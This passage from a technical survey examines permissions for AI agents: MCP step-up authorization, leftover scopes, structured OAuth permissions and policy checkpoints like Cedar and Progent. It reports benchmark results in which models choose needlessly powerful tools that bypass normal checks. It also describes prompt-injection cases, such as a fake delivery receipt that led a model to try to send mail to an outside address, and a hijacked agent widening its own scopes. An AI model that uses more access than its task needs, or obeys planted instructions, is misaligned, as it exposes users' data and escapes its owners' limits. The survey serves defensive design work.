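### Authorized retrieval, unauthorized readers

An agent's answer can itself leak data, as in South's example of the chief financial officer's agent in a group chat. In Okta's version, a junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget, and the agent's answer tells everyone in the channel what the chief executive earns. The analyst's question was legitimate, nobody planted any instructions, and no tool call went to the wrong place.

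"Audience" has two meanings here. In OAuth, the token's audience is the chat service, so the audience check passes. Okta uses the word for the people who read the answer, and OAuth has no field for them because it was designed for apps that return data to the person who authorized the access.

Okta supports its argument with four critical vulnerabilities from 2025, but none of them involved an ordinary group chat. In three of them, the Slack flaw and others in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce's Agentforce, data went to an attacker's server. The destination in the Salesforce case was a domain on the company's trusted list whose registration had expired, and buying it cost $5. The fourth, at ServiceNow, was a login failure that let an attacker impersonate any user by knowing their email address. These cases support Okta's point that systems check who may fetch data more carefully than where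 it goes. They don't show how often colleagues see things they shouldn't. Okta also sells software that limits what an agent retrieves to what everyone in a channel may read.

Readers can also change after the agent has answered, since people who join a channel later may be able to read old messages. Even a careful agent can disclose private information by replying in a shared channel. Suppose a user asks for the June invoice in a channel shared with colleagues. The search returns two invoices and a letter from a divorce lawyer, which matches because it mentions a June invoice. If the agent posts the three file names and asks which one to send, it has followed the request faithfully but also revealed the divorce to the whole channel.

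## Who chooses the scopes, and does asking for them step by step help?

An assistant can leak data only through access it has, so a smaller grant gives it fewer ways to do so. Under MCP, the server has the most influence over the size of the grant. The user can refuse a request but rarely shapes it, and the language model affects the request only through the tools it calls.

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification sets out how a client chooses its first scopes. When the client contacts mail.example.com without a token, the server returns a 401 error, which should name the scopes needed, and the client requests exactly those. If the error names none, the client fetches the server's published description and requests every scope in its "scopes_supported" field. If that field is missing too, the client leaves the scope out of its request, and the authorization server applies its own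 default or refuses the request.

The fallback is safe only if the published list is short. "scopes_supported" is meant to list the minimum scopes for basic functionality, but the name suggests a full catalogue. If an operator reads it that way and also leaves the scopes out of the 401 error, every client that follows the specification will request every scope the server offers.

### Asking for more during a task

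Suppose the user first connected the assistant to mail.example.com to summarise incoming messages, so its token there has only the scope mail:read. The user now asks it to email the June invoice to Ana. The assistant calls the tool for sending mail, and the server returns this:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="mail:send",
  error_description="Sending mail needs further permission"
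```

The rest of the process is called *step-up authorization*:

1. The client adds mail:send to the scopes it has requested before.
2. It opens the consent screen again and requests "mail:read mail:send".
3. If the user approves, the client receives a new token with both scopes.
4. The client repeats the call. If the call still fails after a few tries, the client gives up.

The server should name all the missing scopes in one reply, so that a single call doesn't lead to several consent screens. Clients that act for a user should attempt the step-up, while programs that run under their own identity may stop.

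Asking for scopes step by step has an advantage over asking for them all at the start. The user gets the request for mail:send just when the assistant is about to send something, and a user who only wants summaries never sees that request.

The specification also lets a server base the required scopes on a call's arguments. The mail server could accept mail:send for messages to the user's contacts and require a wider scope, such as mail:send:external, for any other address. Mailing the tax return to a stranger would then bring up a consent screen, unless the user had already approved the wider scope for another message. Servers don't have to do this, though, and one that checks only the tool's name would let the tax return through.

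Ordinary client code runs the step-up, but the model picks the tool, and the tool determines which scope the server requires. If the agent calls a tool that deletes messages when archiving them would be enough, the user gets a request for permission to delete.

### The consent loop

Step-up authorization didn't always work before the July 2026 revision. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test at WunderGraph, a software company whose product offers a company's data to agents as MCP tools. One tool listed employees and required `employees:read`, and another updated an employee's mood and required `employees:write`. The client was the example from MCP's official TypeScript developer kit.

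The client connected with employees:read and listed the employees. When the agent called the update tool, the server returned a 403 error that specified employees:write. The client requested only that scope, so the new token no longer included employees:read. The next call that needed employees:read failed, and the client requested only that scope, so it lost employees:write. The browser kept opening for a new authorization.

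One line of code in the developer kit caused this by replacing the stored scopes instead of adding to them. The kit wasn't clearly wrong, because under the specification at the time, servers were expected to repeat the scopes a client already had. A client could therefore reasonably treat the list in the 403 error as complete. But under MCP's security guidance, servers were supposed to name only the scopes the operation needed. The loop occurred because WunderGraph's server followed that guidance while the kit treated the server's list as complete.

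Soormally argued that the client should keep track of the scopes it already has. A server has the requirements for each operation, but it would have to inspect the client's token to find out which scopes the client holds. The older OAuth standard for bearer tokens also uses the scope value in a 403 error to list what the requested resource needs, not the client's earlier scopes. WunderGraph's errors still list only the required scopes by default, but it added a setting that repeats the old scopes for clients that would otherwise lose them.

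The July 2026 revision settles the question the same way. Servers no longer have to include earlier scopes, and clients must combine the old and new ones themselves. Soormally writes in a follow-up post, *Per-Tool OAuth Scopes for MCP, Derived from Your Schema*, that WunderGraph contributed fixes to both the specification and the developer kit.

The follow-up post also shows how much a server can decide when several scopes would do. One tool reads a secret fact and an employee record. The scope read:fact covers the fact, read:employee and read:private together cover the record, and read:all covers both. If the token already has read:employee and read:private, adding either read:fact or read:all would be enough. WunderGraph's server picks the option with the fewest missing scopes and, in a tie, takes the first one listed, which here is read:fact. If the options were listed in another order,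 it could request read:all. Xu found that the narrowest choice at each step nearly always gives the smallest grant for the whole task, at least at Google, but that doesn't help if the server breaks ties by list order.

Soormally also writes that an agent can step up "without a human in the loop". It can do so only if the authorization server grants the wider scope without asking the user, for example under an administrator's policy. A 403 error would then do little to stop a hijacked agent, because the agent could obtain the missing scope by calling the tool that needs it.

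### Permissions that outlast their use

The rule that fixed the loop has a cost. At every step-up, the client computes

*new request = scopes requested before ∪ scopes named in the 403 error*

The step-up flow can add scopes but has no step that removes them. If a user once asks the assistant to clear out old newsletters, it keeps permission to delete mail for every later task. The access token expires, but the client can use the refresh token to get another with the same scopes. OAuth lets a client request fewer scopes when it refreshes, but the step-up rules don't call for this.

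Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure this kind of leftover access. At each step of a task, they count the permissions that the agent holds but doesn't need at that moment, and add up the counts. Their simplest example is a task that reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message, with a separate permission for each step:

| Step | Unneeded, if granted at the start | Unneeded, if granted on demand | Unneeded, if each permission expires after its step |
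|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Configure | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Send | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Granting scopes on demand keeps the agent from having access too early, but it doesn't reduce the access left over after use, which is 3 in both cases.

Yu and colleagues repeated the count on 12 scripted workflows of four to seven steps. The total averaged 26 when the agent received all the task's permissions at the start and 13 when it received them on demand. Under both methods, the leftover part was 13, and the agent still held an average of 5.5 permissions when the task ended. Granting every permission in the service gave a total of about 117, mostly from permissions the task never needed.

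These numbers follow from how the workflows were built. Each step needs one permission that no other step uses, so a task with *n* steps always has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 units of leftover access, which is 6 for four steps and 21 for seven. Real agents often return to the same file service or mailbox, so less of their access would count as leftover. The simulation doesn't cover MCP either, but its on-demand policy adds permissions and never removes them, as MCP's step-up does.

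A small test shows how an attacker could use leftover access. Qwen2 7B, an old and small language model, read a message, drafted a reply, sent it and archived the original. After the send, a fake delivery receipt included an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to do so in all 12 attack runs. The message went out only in the nine runs where the permission to send was still active, since it had expired in the other three. The model completed the user's task in all 12 runs.

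Expiry worked here because the attack came after the last legitimate send. In the invoice example, the assistant reads the planted file before it has sent anything, so it still needs mail:send, and the permission would not have expired when it writes to the stranger. Yu and colleagues also told the system in advance which permission each step required. A real system would have to guess, and a wrong guess would either leave a permission active too long or interrupt the user again.

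*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes making expiry routine. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily add more, up to a limit its owner has set. Each added permission expires and uses part of a budget, and powerful permissions and repeated requests use more of it. The agent would know these amounts and could return permissions early. Because data stays in the model's context after the permission to read it has ended, a session that has read private data stays marked as having done so, and the system can later refuse it an outside channel. Nobody has tested the scheme yet.

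### Do agents choose modest tools?

Because the agent's tool calls determine which scopes its client requests, step-up works better with an agent that chooses tools no more powerful than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to test whether agents do this. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools that can all complete it, three ordinary and three more powerful than necessary. For example, to change an employee's manager, the agent can use the standard personnel form or write directly to the database and bypass the usual checks. The ordinary tools return a temporary error at first, such as a lost connection.

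The benchmark counts a failure when the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made the behaviour much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

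General safety training didn't reliably reduce models' use of needlessly powerful tools. Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests cut its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A model that has learned to refuse harmful tasks can still use more access than it needs for legitimate ones. Yang and colleagues got better results by training models specifically to prefer less powerful tools, which reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

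*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates. It tested ten models on *skills*, which are written instructions for one kind of task that also state what the agent may do. The models first had to choose the least powerful skill that was sufficient for the task from a list of 20, and failed in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases. In a separate test, the models received the right skill, with its limits stated in plain language, and had to choose from at least 56 tools. They failed in 45.2% to 66.6% of cases. When a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details, at least three quarters of each model's answers failed.

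Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 56.8% of the tool choices in FORTIS, although it was among the most restrained models in ToolPrivBench. The two benchmarks define failure differently. FORTIS specifies the smallest set of tools for each request and counts an answer as over-privileged if it includes any other tool, even a harmless one. It also counts empty answers as failures. ToolPrivBench doesn't count using a powerful tool as a failure if the agent has already tried each ordinary tool once. The FORTIS rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often agents take dangerous shortcuts, and the ToolPrivBench rates are probably too low.

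In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran ToolPrivBench on eight models and also checked what the models did after the point where the benchmark stops counting. By the benchmark's measure, Kimi K2.5 failed in 18% of scenarios, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. None of that use was necessary, because the ordinary tools would have worked on a second try.

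The researchers added a short label to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". They also tried an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after an error. The table gives the share of scenarios that the agent completed without any powerful tool:

| Model | Neither | Label | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
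| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |

The label alone mostly changed the order in which agents tried their tools. It cut Qwen3.5-397B's failures from 38.4% to 19.1% by the benchmark's measure, but most of those runs still ended with a powerful tool, only later. The instruction helped more, probably because it told the agent to retry. Claude, by contrast, scored low because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, which is safe but leaves the task undone.

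The labels don't need to be exact. On two small models, most of the benefit remained after the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. But whoever writes the labels must be trustworthy. In MCP, the server describes its own tools, so a dishonest server could label a dangerous tool as harmless. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as a low-overhead addition to enforcement outside the model, not a replacement for it.

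All three tests use simulated tools, and the newest models they cover, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been replaced. Newer models may show more restraint, but FORTIS gives no reason to assume so, because GPT-5.5 failed more often than the smaller and older GPT-5.4-mini in both FORTIS tests.

### What the person approving can know

If neither the server nor the agent reliably keeps requests small, the decision falls to whoever approves them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Users may have clicked without reading, or most of the requests may have been reasonable. The figure doesn't show which, because it only measures what users clicked.

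Some ways of installing an app don't show users its permissions, so users can't understand what they are granting. *Lost in Permissions* compares three ways of installing the Wikipedia app for Microsoft 365, through Word, Teams and Microsoft's online marketplace. Only Teams showed any information about the app's permissions. The researchers collected more than 8,000 apps but could match a description with a list of permissions for only 1,069. They often had to install marketplace apps in a test organisation to find out which permissions the apps requested.

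They then grouped the 1,069 apps by purpose and looked for those whose permissions were unusual for their group. Three detection methods agreed on 139 apps, or 13%. An unusual list isn't always an excessive one, and some of these apps requested less than their peers. The researchers examined eight by hand and report that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, though their own descriptions of the cases clearly support only four:

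- Vacation Tracker, which manages time off, could edit the calendar events of every user in the organisation.
- Seismic for Outlook, a sales tool, could read the organisation's entire directory.
- monday.com, a project planner, could change how every user logs in.
- Officely, which books desks, could delete messages from any chat.

At least some of these permissions work without a signed-in user, so they aren't limited by a user's own rights. That limit keeps a junior employee's assistant out of the payroll files.

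Comparing an app with its peers can also miss excessive requests that the peers make too. HubSpot and Applauz, which the researchers classed as notification tools, requested access to read Teams conversations. The method treated this as normal because many notification apps request the same access. The study examined only requests, so it doesn't show whether any of these apps misused their access.

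Since Microsoft changed its security baseline in mid-2025, administrators rather than ordinary users have had to approve new third-party apps, according to *Lost in Permissions*. An administrator is more likely to recognise that a desk-booking app shouldn't be able to delete chats. But the administrator approves the app long before anyone gives it a task, such as emailing an invoice, and knows even less than the user about what that task will need.

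### Optional scopes

A consent screen usually makes the user accept or refuse all the requested scopes together. OAuth has always let an authorization server grant narrower access than the client requested, and some large services use this. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline*, GitHub lets users edit the requested scopes, and Google shows checkboxes for many of its scopes.

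Cloudflare, which runs network and hosting services for websites, introduced a version of OAuth consent in 2026 in which the app's developer decides which permissions users may decline. Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez give MCP servers as a main reason in *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent*. Such a server may request broad permissions because an agent could in theory use all of them, but most users wouldn't want an agent to have that much access.

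The developer marks each scope as required or optional. In the example from Vargas and colleagues, an app requires permission to read the user's details and write scripts, but the user may refuse it access to stored data and website settings. The token includes only the scopes the user left selected, so the app has to check which ones it received. Cloudflare has also extended this to its own command-line tool and to the MCP server for its API. An earlier change, described in Cloudflare's *Improved OAuth experience for consent and management* (2026), lets users choose which of their accounts an app can reach.

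Partial consent can remove sinks that a task doesn't need. The assistant described earlier could read four services and write to three, which gave it 12 paths for a leak. If the user declines write access to the calendar and the code repository, the mail service is the only sink left, and the number of paths falls to four. Users can do this without knowing about prompt injection, by refusing permissions that seem unnecessary. Cloudflare's *Authorizing an application* describes a "Read only" button that declines all the optional write permissions at once.

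The developer can still mark every scope as required. Cloudflare also selects all the requested permissions by default, so a user who clicks straight through grants them all. The user can revoke an app's access later, but has to remember to visit a settings page.

MCP's step-up rules can also undo a refusal. The client adds new scopes to those it *requested* before, including any the user declined. Suppose the user declines to let the assistant delete files. When the assistant later needs permission to share a file, a client that follows the rule literally requests both sharing and deletion. With a default like Cloudflare's, the box for deletion would be ticked again. Another passage of the specification tells clients to keep the scopes previously *granted*, which would avoid this, so the problem may only be one of wording, which a later revision could fix.

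For the invoice task, the user has nothing to decline, because refusing either files:read or mail:send would stop the task along with the leak.

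## Do structured permissions close the gap?

The user could accept the invoice and refuse the tax return if the consent request included the file and the recipient. OAuth has had a standard format for such requests since May 2023. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396; Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) adds a parameter called "authorization_details", which a client can send wherever it can send a scope. One example in the RFC is a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant, which an ordinary scope such as "payments" can't express.

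### The invoice as a structured permission

The parameter holds a list of objects in JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values. Each object must have a type, and the standard offers five more fields that any service may use:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| type | The kind of permission, which determines the other fields an object may have |
| locations | The servers where the permission applies |
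| actions | What the client may do, such as "read" |
| datatypes | The kinds of data it may do this to, such as "contacts" |
| identifier | One particular resource, such as an account number |
| privileges | A level of access, such as "admin" |

A service can also add its own fields, as a bank would for the amount and payee of a transfer. If the mail service in the invoice example defined fields for recipients and attachments, the permission could look like this:

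```
[
  {
    "type": "file_access",
    "locations": ["https://files.example.com"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "invoice-june.pdf"
  },
  {
    "type": "mail_message",
    "locations": ["https://mail.example.com"],
    "actions": ["send"],
    "recipients": ["ana@example.com"],
    "attachments": ["invoice-june.pdf"]
  }
]
```

With this permission, the mail server can refuse the message to the stranger. Each object also has its own location, so reading applies only at the file server and sending only at the mail server. A single token with two scopes and two audiences couldn't tie each scope to its own server.

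Lodderstedt and colleagues let every value in one standard field of an object combine with every value in the others, so two actions and two data types allow all four combinations. Separate objects avoid this. If the user also wants to send a medical report to a doctor, the assistant can request another mail object that lists only the doctor and the report, and neither object allows the report to go to Ana. Separate scopes for recipients and files couldn't prevent that.

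The assistant can't name "invoice-june.pdf" in its first request because it doesn't learn the name until it has searched the files. The standard partly solves this by letting the client leave a value open for the user to fill in on the consent screen. In one of its examples, an app asks to read a medical record without giving a number, the user picks the record, and the authorization server returns the number with the token. Here, the user would have to find the June invoice in a list of files, which is the task they wanted the assistant to do.

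The other difficulty is that the mail server receives only the attachment's contents and a file name that the assistant chose. A hijacked assistant could attach the tax return under the name "invoice-june.pdf", and the mail server would have no way to detect the switch. But the message could still go only to Ana, so the recipient field provides most of the protection.

### Who defines a type and who checks it

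The mail_message type above is invented, and the standard doesn't define any types for mail or files. Whoever runs an API designs its types, and the authorization server controls how they are interpreted. The server must reject a request that has an unknown type, an unknown field or an invalid value. If the user consents, it attaches the approved details to the token or supplies them when the resource server queries it. The resource server then has to check each call against those details.

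Structured permissions take more work to add than scopes. For each type, the operator has to write a consent screen that displays its fields, decide how the details appear in tokens and program the API to enforce them. The standard's main example is a payment in open banking, where outside apps start transfers from a customer's account. Banks have a good reason to do the extra work because a mistake costs money. The operator of a file service that has used files:read for years has less reason, and MCP's rules for choosing scopes and requesting more are written for scope strings.

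A new client also has no standard way to learn how to fill in an unfamiliar type. An authorization server can publish the names of its types, but the standard doesn't define a way to describe them, so clients depend on private agreements with each service (Zehavi, 2026). *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, Zehavi's June 2026 draft, proposes publishing descriptions that clients can discover, along with an error for requests whose details are insufficient. The draft would matter more for agents than for banking apps, because banking app developers can read a manual before they write any code.

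Even with published descriptions, two services could interpret the same permission differently. A schema can specify that "recipients" is a list of email addresses without specifying whether the limit covers people copied in on the message. If one mail service checks only the "To" line and another checks every recipient, the same JSON lets the assistant copy in the stranger at the first service but not at the second.

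Comparing permissions has the same problem. When a client asks for a token with fewer rights, the authorization server has to check whether the new request is smaller than the old one. Lodderstedt and colleagues state that there is "no standardized mechanism" for comparing two arbitrary requests. For example, "write" may include "read" at one API but not at another. Each type therefore needs its own comparison rules, as each provider's scopes do now.

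With detailed requests, the authorization server would also learn which file the user is sending and to whom, for every task. The ordinary OAuth flow passes the request through the user's browser, where these details could leak or be altered. The standard recommends measures such as encrypting the request or sending it directly to the authorization server beforehand.

### Three drafts written for agents

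Several people have proposed formats specifically for agents. The three proposals below are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and which expire after six months unless renewed.

Chen, Chen and Su (2026), in *Structured and Constraint Extensions for OAuth Scopes*, keep the scope parameter and put the structure inside the string. A scope has a resource type, an action, a target and optional constraints, separated by colons. The authors, who work at China Mobile, designed it for assistants that install skills made by others. The invoice permission would need two strings:

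```
file:read:invoice-june.pdf
mail:send:ana@example.com:attachment=invoice-june.pdf
```

The idea predates AI agents. Basney (2019) mentions in a mailing-list post, *Transaction Authorization or why we need to re-think OAuth scopes*, that the SciTokens project was already using scopes such as "read:/foo". The main attraction of the idea is that existing OAuth software can carry such strings unchanged. For safety, a server that supports the format but doesn't recognise part of a string should treat the whole string as granting nothing.

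The draft's grammar has an error, though. A comment excludes colons from each part, but the rule next to it allows them. In one of the draft's examples, "net:connect:api.example.com:443", a program could read the target as port 443 at that address, or as the address alone with "443" as a constraint of unknown meaning. A later version could fix this easily, but the draft expired on 2 September 2026. The draft also doesn't define how to compare two sets of constraints.

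*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes a way to reduce the number of consent screens without changing the scopes themselves. Each tool's description would list the scopes the tool requires, which MCP has no standard way to do. The agent plans its steps, collects the scopes for all of them, drops any already covered by a broader one, and asks the user for consent once per authorization server. For a plan to read a document, update it and create a calendar event, the agent would request only drive.write and calendar.write, provided the service has declared that drive.write includes drive.read.

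In the invoice example, the aggregated request again contains files:read and mail:send. It may even be riskier than step-up authorization, because the agent holds every scope from the start. Jia and Peng, of Huawei, acknowledge this and recommend exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step and revoking it at the end. MCP's step-up rules don't include a step for removing scopes. Jia and Peng also warn that users may approve a long list without understanding it, and suggest grouping the scopes by step on the consent screen. The draft is an individual submission, and its current version expires on 15 February 2027.

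*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) goes furthest. An AAP token includes the agent's identity, the task and its purpose, and a list of *capabilities*, each pairing an action with limits on its use. A capability for web searches could allow 50 requests an hour on one domain, within a set period. The academic database that locked Charlie's account could have set such a limit for the research assistant.

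Unlike the other two drafts, AAP specifies how to check its limits, and the details show how much precision this takes:

- **Rate.** The first version counts an hourly limit from the start of each clock hour. An agent limited to 50 requests could make 50 at 10:59 and 50 more at 11:00. It also counts requests for each token separately, so an agent that gets a new token every 15 minutes could make 200 requests an hour.
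- **Domain.** A limit to example.org also covers its subdomains, because the check accepts any domain that ends with the permitted one. If a programmer implements this as a plain comparison of text, the check also accepts notexample.org, which an attacker could register.
- **Time.** The server uses its own clock, and may tolerate a difference of up to five minutes.

The domain limit applies to the address of the request, which for an email is mail.example.com, whoever the recipient is. Using AAP's standard limits, the server could restrict the assistant to one message but not to a message for Ana, although an organisation could add its own limit on recipients.

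The purpose field does not guarantee that a request matches what the user asked for. The second version, *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), requires servers to reject requests that clearly fall outside the declared purpose, but it lets each server choose the method and makes checking the purpose's meaning optional. The mandatory structural check only establishes that the purpose isn't empty. The profile also mostly assumes that an agent acts under its own identity with an operator's approval, so no user sees a consent screen. Cruz's individual draft expired in August 2026.

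### Rules checked at every call

All these formats need the service's cooperation, because its resource server has to read and enforce the new details. A company can instead leave the file and mail services unchanged and put a program between its agents and their tools. The program checks each call, including its values, against a list of rules before passing it on.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers such a checkpoint for agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, it intercepts every agent action that goes through AWS's gateway. Its rules use Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. A Cedar rule for the invoice could look like this:

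```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant-42",
  action == Action::"send_message",
  resource == Server::"mail.example.com"
) when {
  context.input.to == "ana@example.com"
};
```

The rule's first part covers who may do what and where, and the condition after "when" checks the values in the call. When the assistant tries to mail the tax return to the stranger, the first part matches but the condition fails, so the rule doesn't apply. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that Cedar refuses any call that no "permit" rule allows. A matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit", so a company can add a ban without reviewing its other rules.

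Writing the rules correctly is still hard. AWS's example refund tool should allow refunds of $500 or less, but the sample rule only allows amounts under $500. Mistakes in "forbid" rules can be more dangerous. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error during evaluation. If a "forbid" rule fails this way, for example because it reads a value that the call doesn't have, a "permit" rule can let the call through. Cedar has a validator to help rule writers catch mistakes beforehand.

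*Cedar* (2024) also describes a translation of rules into formal logic that lets a program check, for example, whether rewriting a set of rules has changed what they allow. The program is an *SMT solver*, which searches for values that satisfy given logical conditions.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of comparison to agents while they work. Its rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on the call's arguments. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers. After a blocked call, the agent receives an error message and can continue with the task, so it could still send Ana her invoice after a failed attempt to write to the stranger.

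A language model drafts Progent's rules from the user's request and revises them as the task proceeds. The solver compares each revision with the current rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, and P′ is the proposed revision, Progent accepts it automatically only when

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

This is the subset test that Xu used for scopes, but it also checks the values in the calls. Suppose the rules allow messages to any address at example.com. A revision that allows only Ana passes, but one that adds the stranger needs approval because the solver finds a message that the old rules would have blocked. A revision that adds some calls and removes others also needs approval, so Progent doesn't have to decide which of two permissions is smaller when neither includes the other.

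### What Progent achieved in tests

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks, in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. GPT-4o ran the agent and also wrote the rules. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Setup | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Rules written once, from the user's request | 2.5% |
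| Rules revised during the task, all changes approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Rules and all expansions reviewed by a person | 0% |

The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

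One competing defence in the AgentDojo test restricted the agent to the tools its task needed but ignored their arguments, much as a narrow set of scopes does. It blocked fewer attacks than Progent and also prevented more legitimate work, because a tool was either unavailable or open to any recipient. This supports checking the arguments of a tool call as well as which tool is called.

Some of the figures are favourable to Progent. The 0% assumes a careful reviewer who recognises a malicious address. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that persuade the agent to book a different but legitimate hotel, which no rule about permitted calls would catch. The tests always allowed harmless-looking read-only tools, so the agent could have opened private files, though not sent them. GPT-4o is also an old model. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, fell for only 6.8% of the attacks without any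 defence, and 0.5% with Progent.

Only 6% of the proposed revisions needed approval, which suggests that users wouldn't face a prompt at every step. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, and that planted text in a tool's result may lead it to loosen them. The current version requires approval for any loosening, so the objection now applies to whoever approves it. The paper also points out that Progent checks only tool calls, not the agent's written answers. Progent wouldn't stop the agent that reveals the chief executive's salary in a group chat if the answer isn't a tool call.

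Stricter checks can also stop agents from completing useful work. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, put a checkpoint with Cedar rules between agents and simulated versions of two office systems, Jira and ServiceNow. The checkpoint also removes protected records and fields from replies before the agent receives them. In 3,621 trials with four models, it reduced the share of trials in which protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden change went through, from 57.6% to 0.2%. It also reduced task completion from 79.1% to 60.9%. But many of the unprotected agents' successes involved a violation, and the share of tasks completed without one was about 22 percentage points higher with the checkpoint.

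### What agent frameworks check by default

Most developers build agents with frameworks, which are libraries that connect a model to its tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined three of them in June 2026: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. He read specific versions of their public code and traced a call from the model's output to execution. In each one, he looked for a check that compares the call's actual values with a policy and blocks the call if they violate it.

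All three frameworks limit which tools the model can use, but none checks the argument values by default. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the arguments the model supplied. They may check the format of the arguments, but an attacker's account number has the same format as a customer's. Stripe's toolkit adds keys with restricted rights and a list of permitted actions, but its public code forwards the amount and the customer as the model wrote them.

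Mellafe Zuvic then wrote a tool that changes the account receiving a merchant's payouts, and gave LangChain a handwritten call to it with an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call, and LlamaIndex did the same in a similar test. The payment system was simulated, and because the call was written by hand, the test shows what happens after an attack has fooled the model, not how often that occurs. In separate tests of 27 models, 12 cheaper ones attempted an unauthorized call in 60.3% of trials on average, and 15 flagship models in 18.9%.

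His own checkpoint, ScopeGate, refused the same payout because the account wasn't on a list the operator had written. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized calls by a model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls. These are small tests by the tool's author, and the prepared attacks exposed a flaw in an early version. That version rejected only amounts greater than the limit, so it accepted "NaN" ("not a number"), which is never greater than any limit.

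The audit covers only the defaults of three frameworks. A developer can add a confirmation step or a policy check to any of them, and Shi and colleagues have connected Progent to LangChain. Stripe may also run checks on its own servers that the public code doesn't show. But with the defaults, an agent's permissions work much like scopes, limiting which operations it can perform but not the values it passes to them.

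### The three tests again

The three tests for a machine-interpretable permission were whether it covers a call including its values, which of two permissions allows more, and where the data may go. The new formats do better than scope strings, to different degrees:

| Format | Covers the values? | Comparable by a program? | Limits the recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope string | No | Only with the provider's tables | No |
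| RFC 9396 object | Yes, if the type has the field | Only with rules for that type | If the type has the field |
| Four-part scope | Yes, in target and constraints | No method defined | If the service defines it |
| AAP capability | Rate, domain, time and some others | Mostly, for numbers and lists | Not among the standard limits |
| Cedar or Progent rule | Yes, all arguments | Yes, with a solver | Yes |

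Even the last row meets the third test only for individual calls. A rule that allows messages to Ana doesn't track whether a message's text came from the invoice or the tax return.

Someone also has to choose the values that a permission covers. Each value must be either fixed when the user consents or left as a range. A range allows more than the task needs, as a $500 limit does for a $100 transfer, but it is unavoidable when the value depends on something the agent has yet to look up, such as a bank balance.

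A good argument for ranges is that exact values would need a new approval for nearly every call. Shi and colleagues argue that so many approvals take too much effort and remove the benefit of having an agent. With a range, the user can approve one limit that covers a month of small payments. South recommended budgets and approved targets for the same reason.

The risk from slack in a permission depends on which value is left open. If the payee is fixed as Bob and the amount can go up to $500, an attacker can at worst cause Bob to be overpaid, but if the amount is fixed at $100 and the payee is open, the attacker can take the $100. In the invoice task, a permission to send any file from the invoices folder to Ana leaves little to steal, while a permission to send only the June invoice to any address lets an attacker send it to a stranger. A sensible permission would therefore fix the destination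 exactly and allow a range in the other values.

Ana's address still has to get into the rule. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of a policy may come from a model's output, because an injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the rule. This restriction works for a merchant with one payout account, because an operator can list that account in advance. But an operator could not have listed Ana's address, which first appears in the user's request.

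## Can permission be derived from the user's task?

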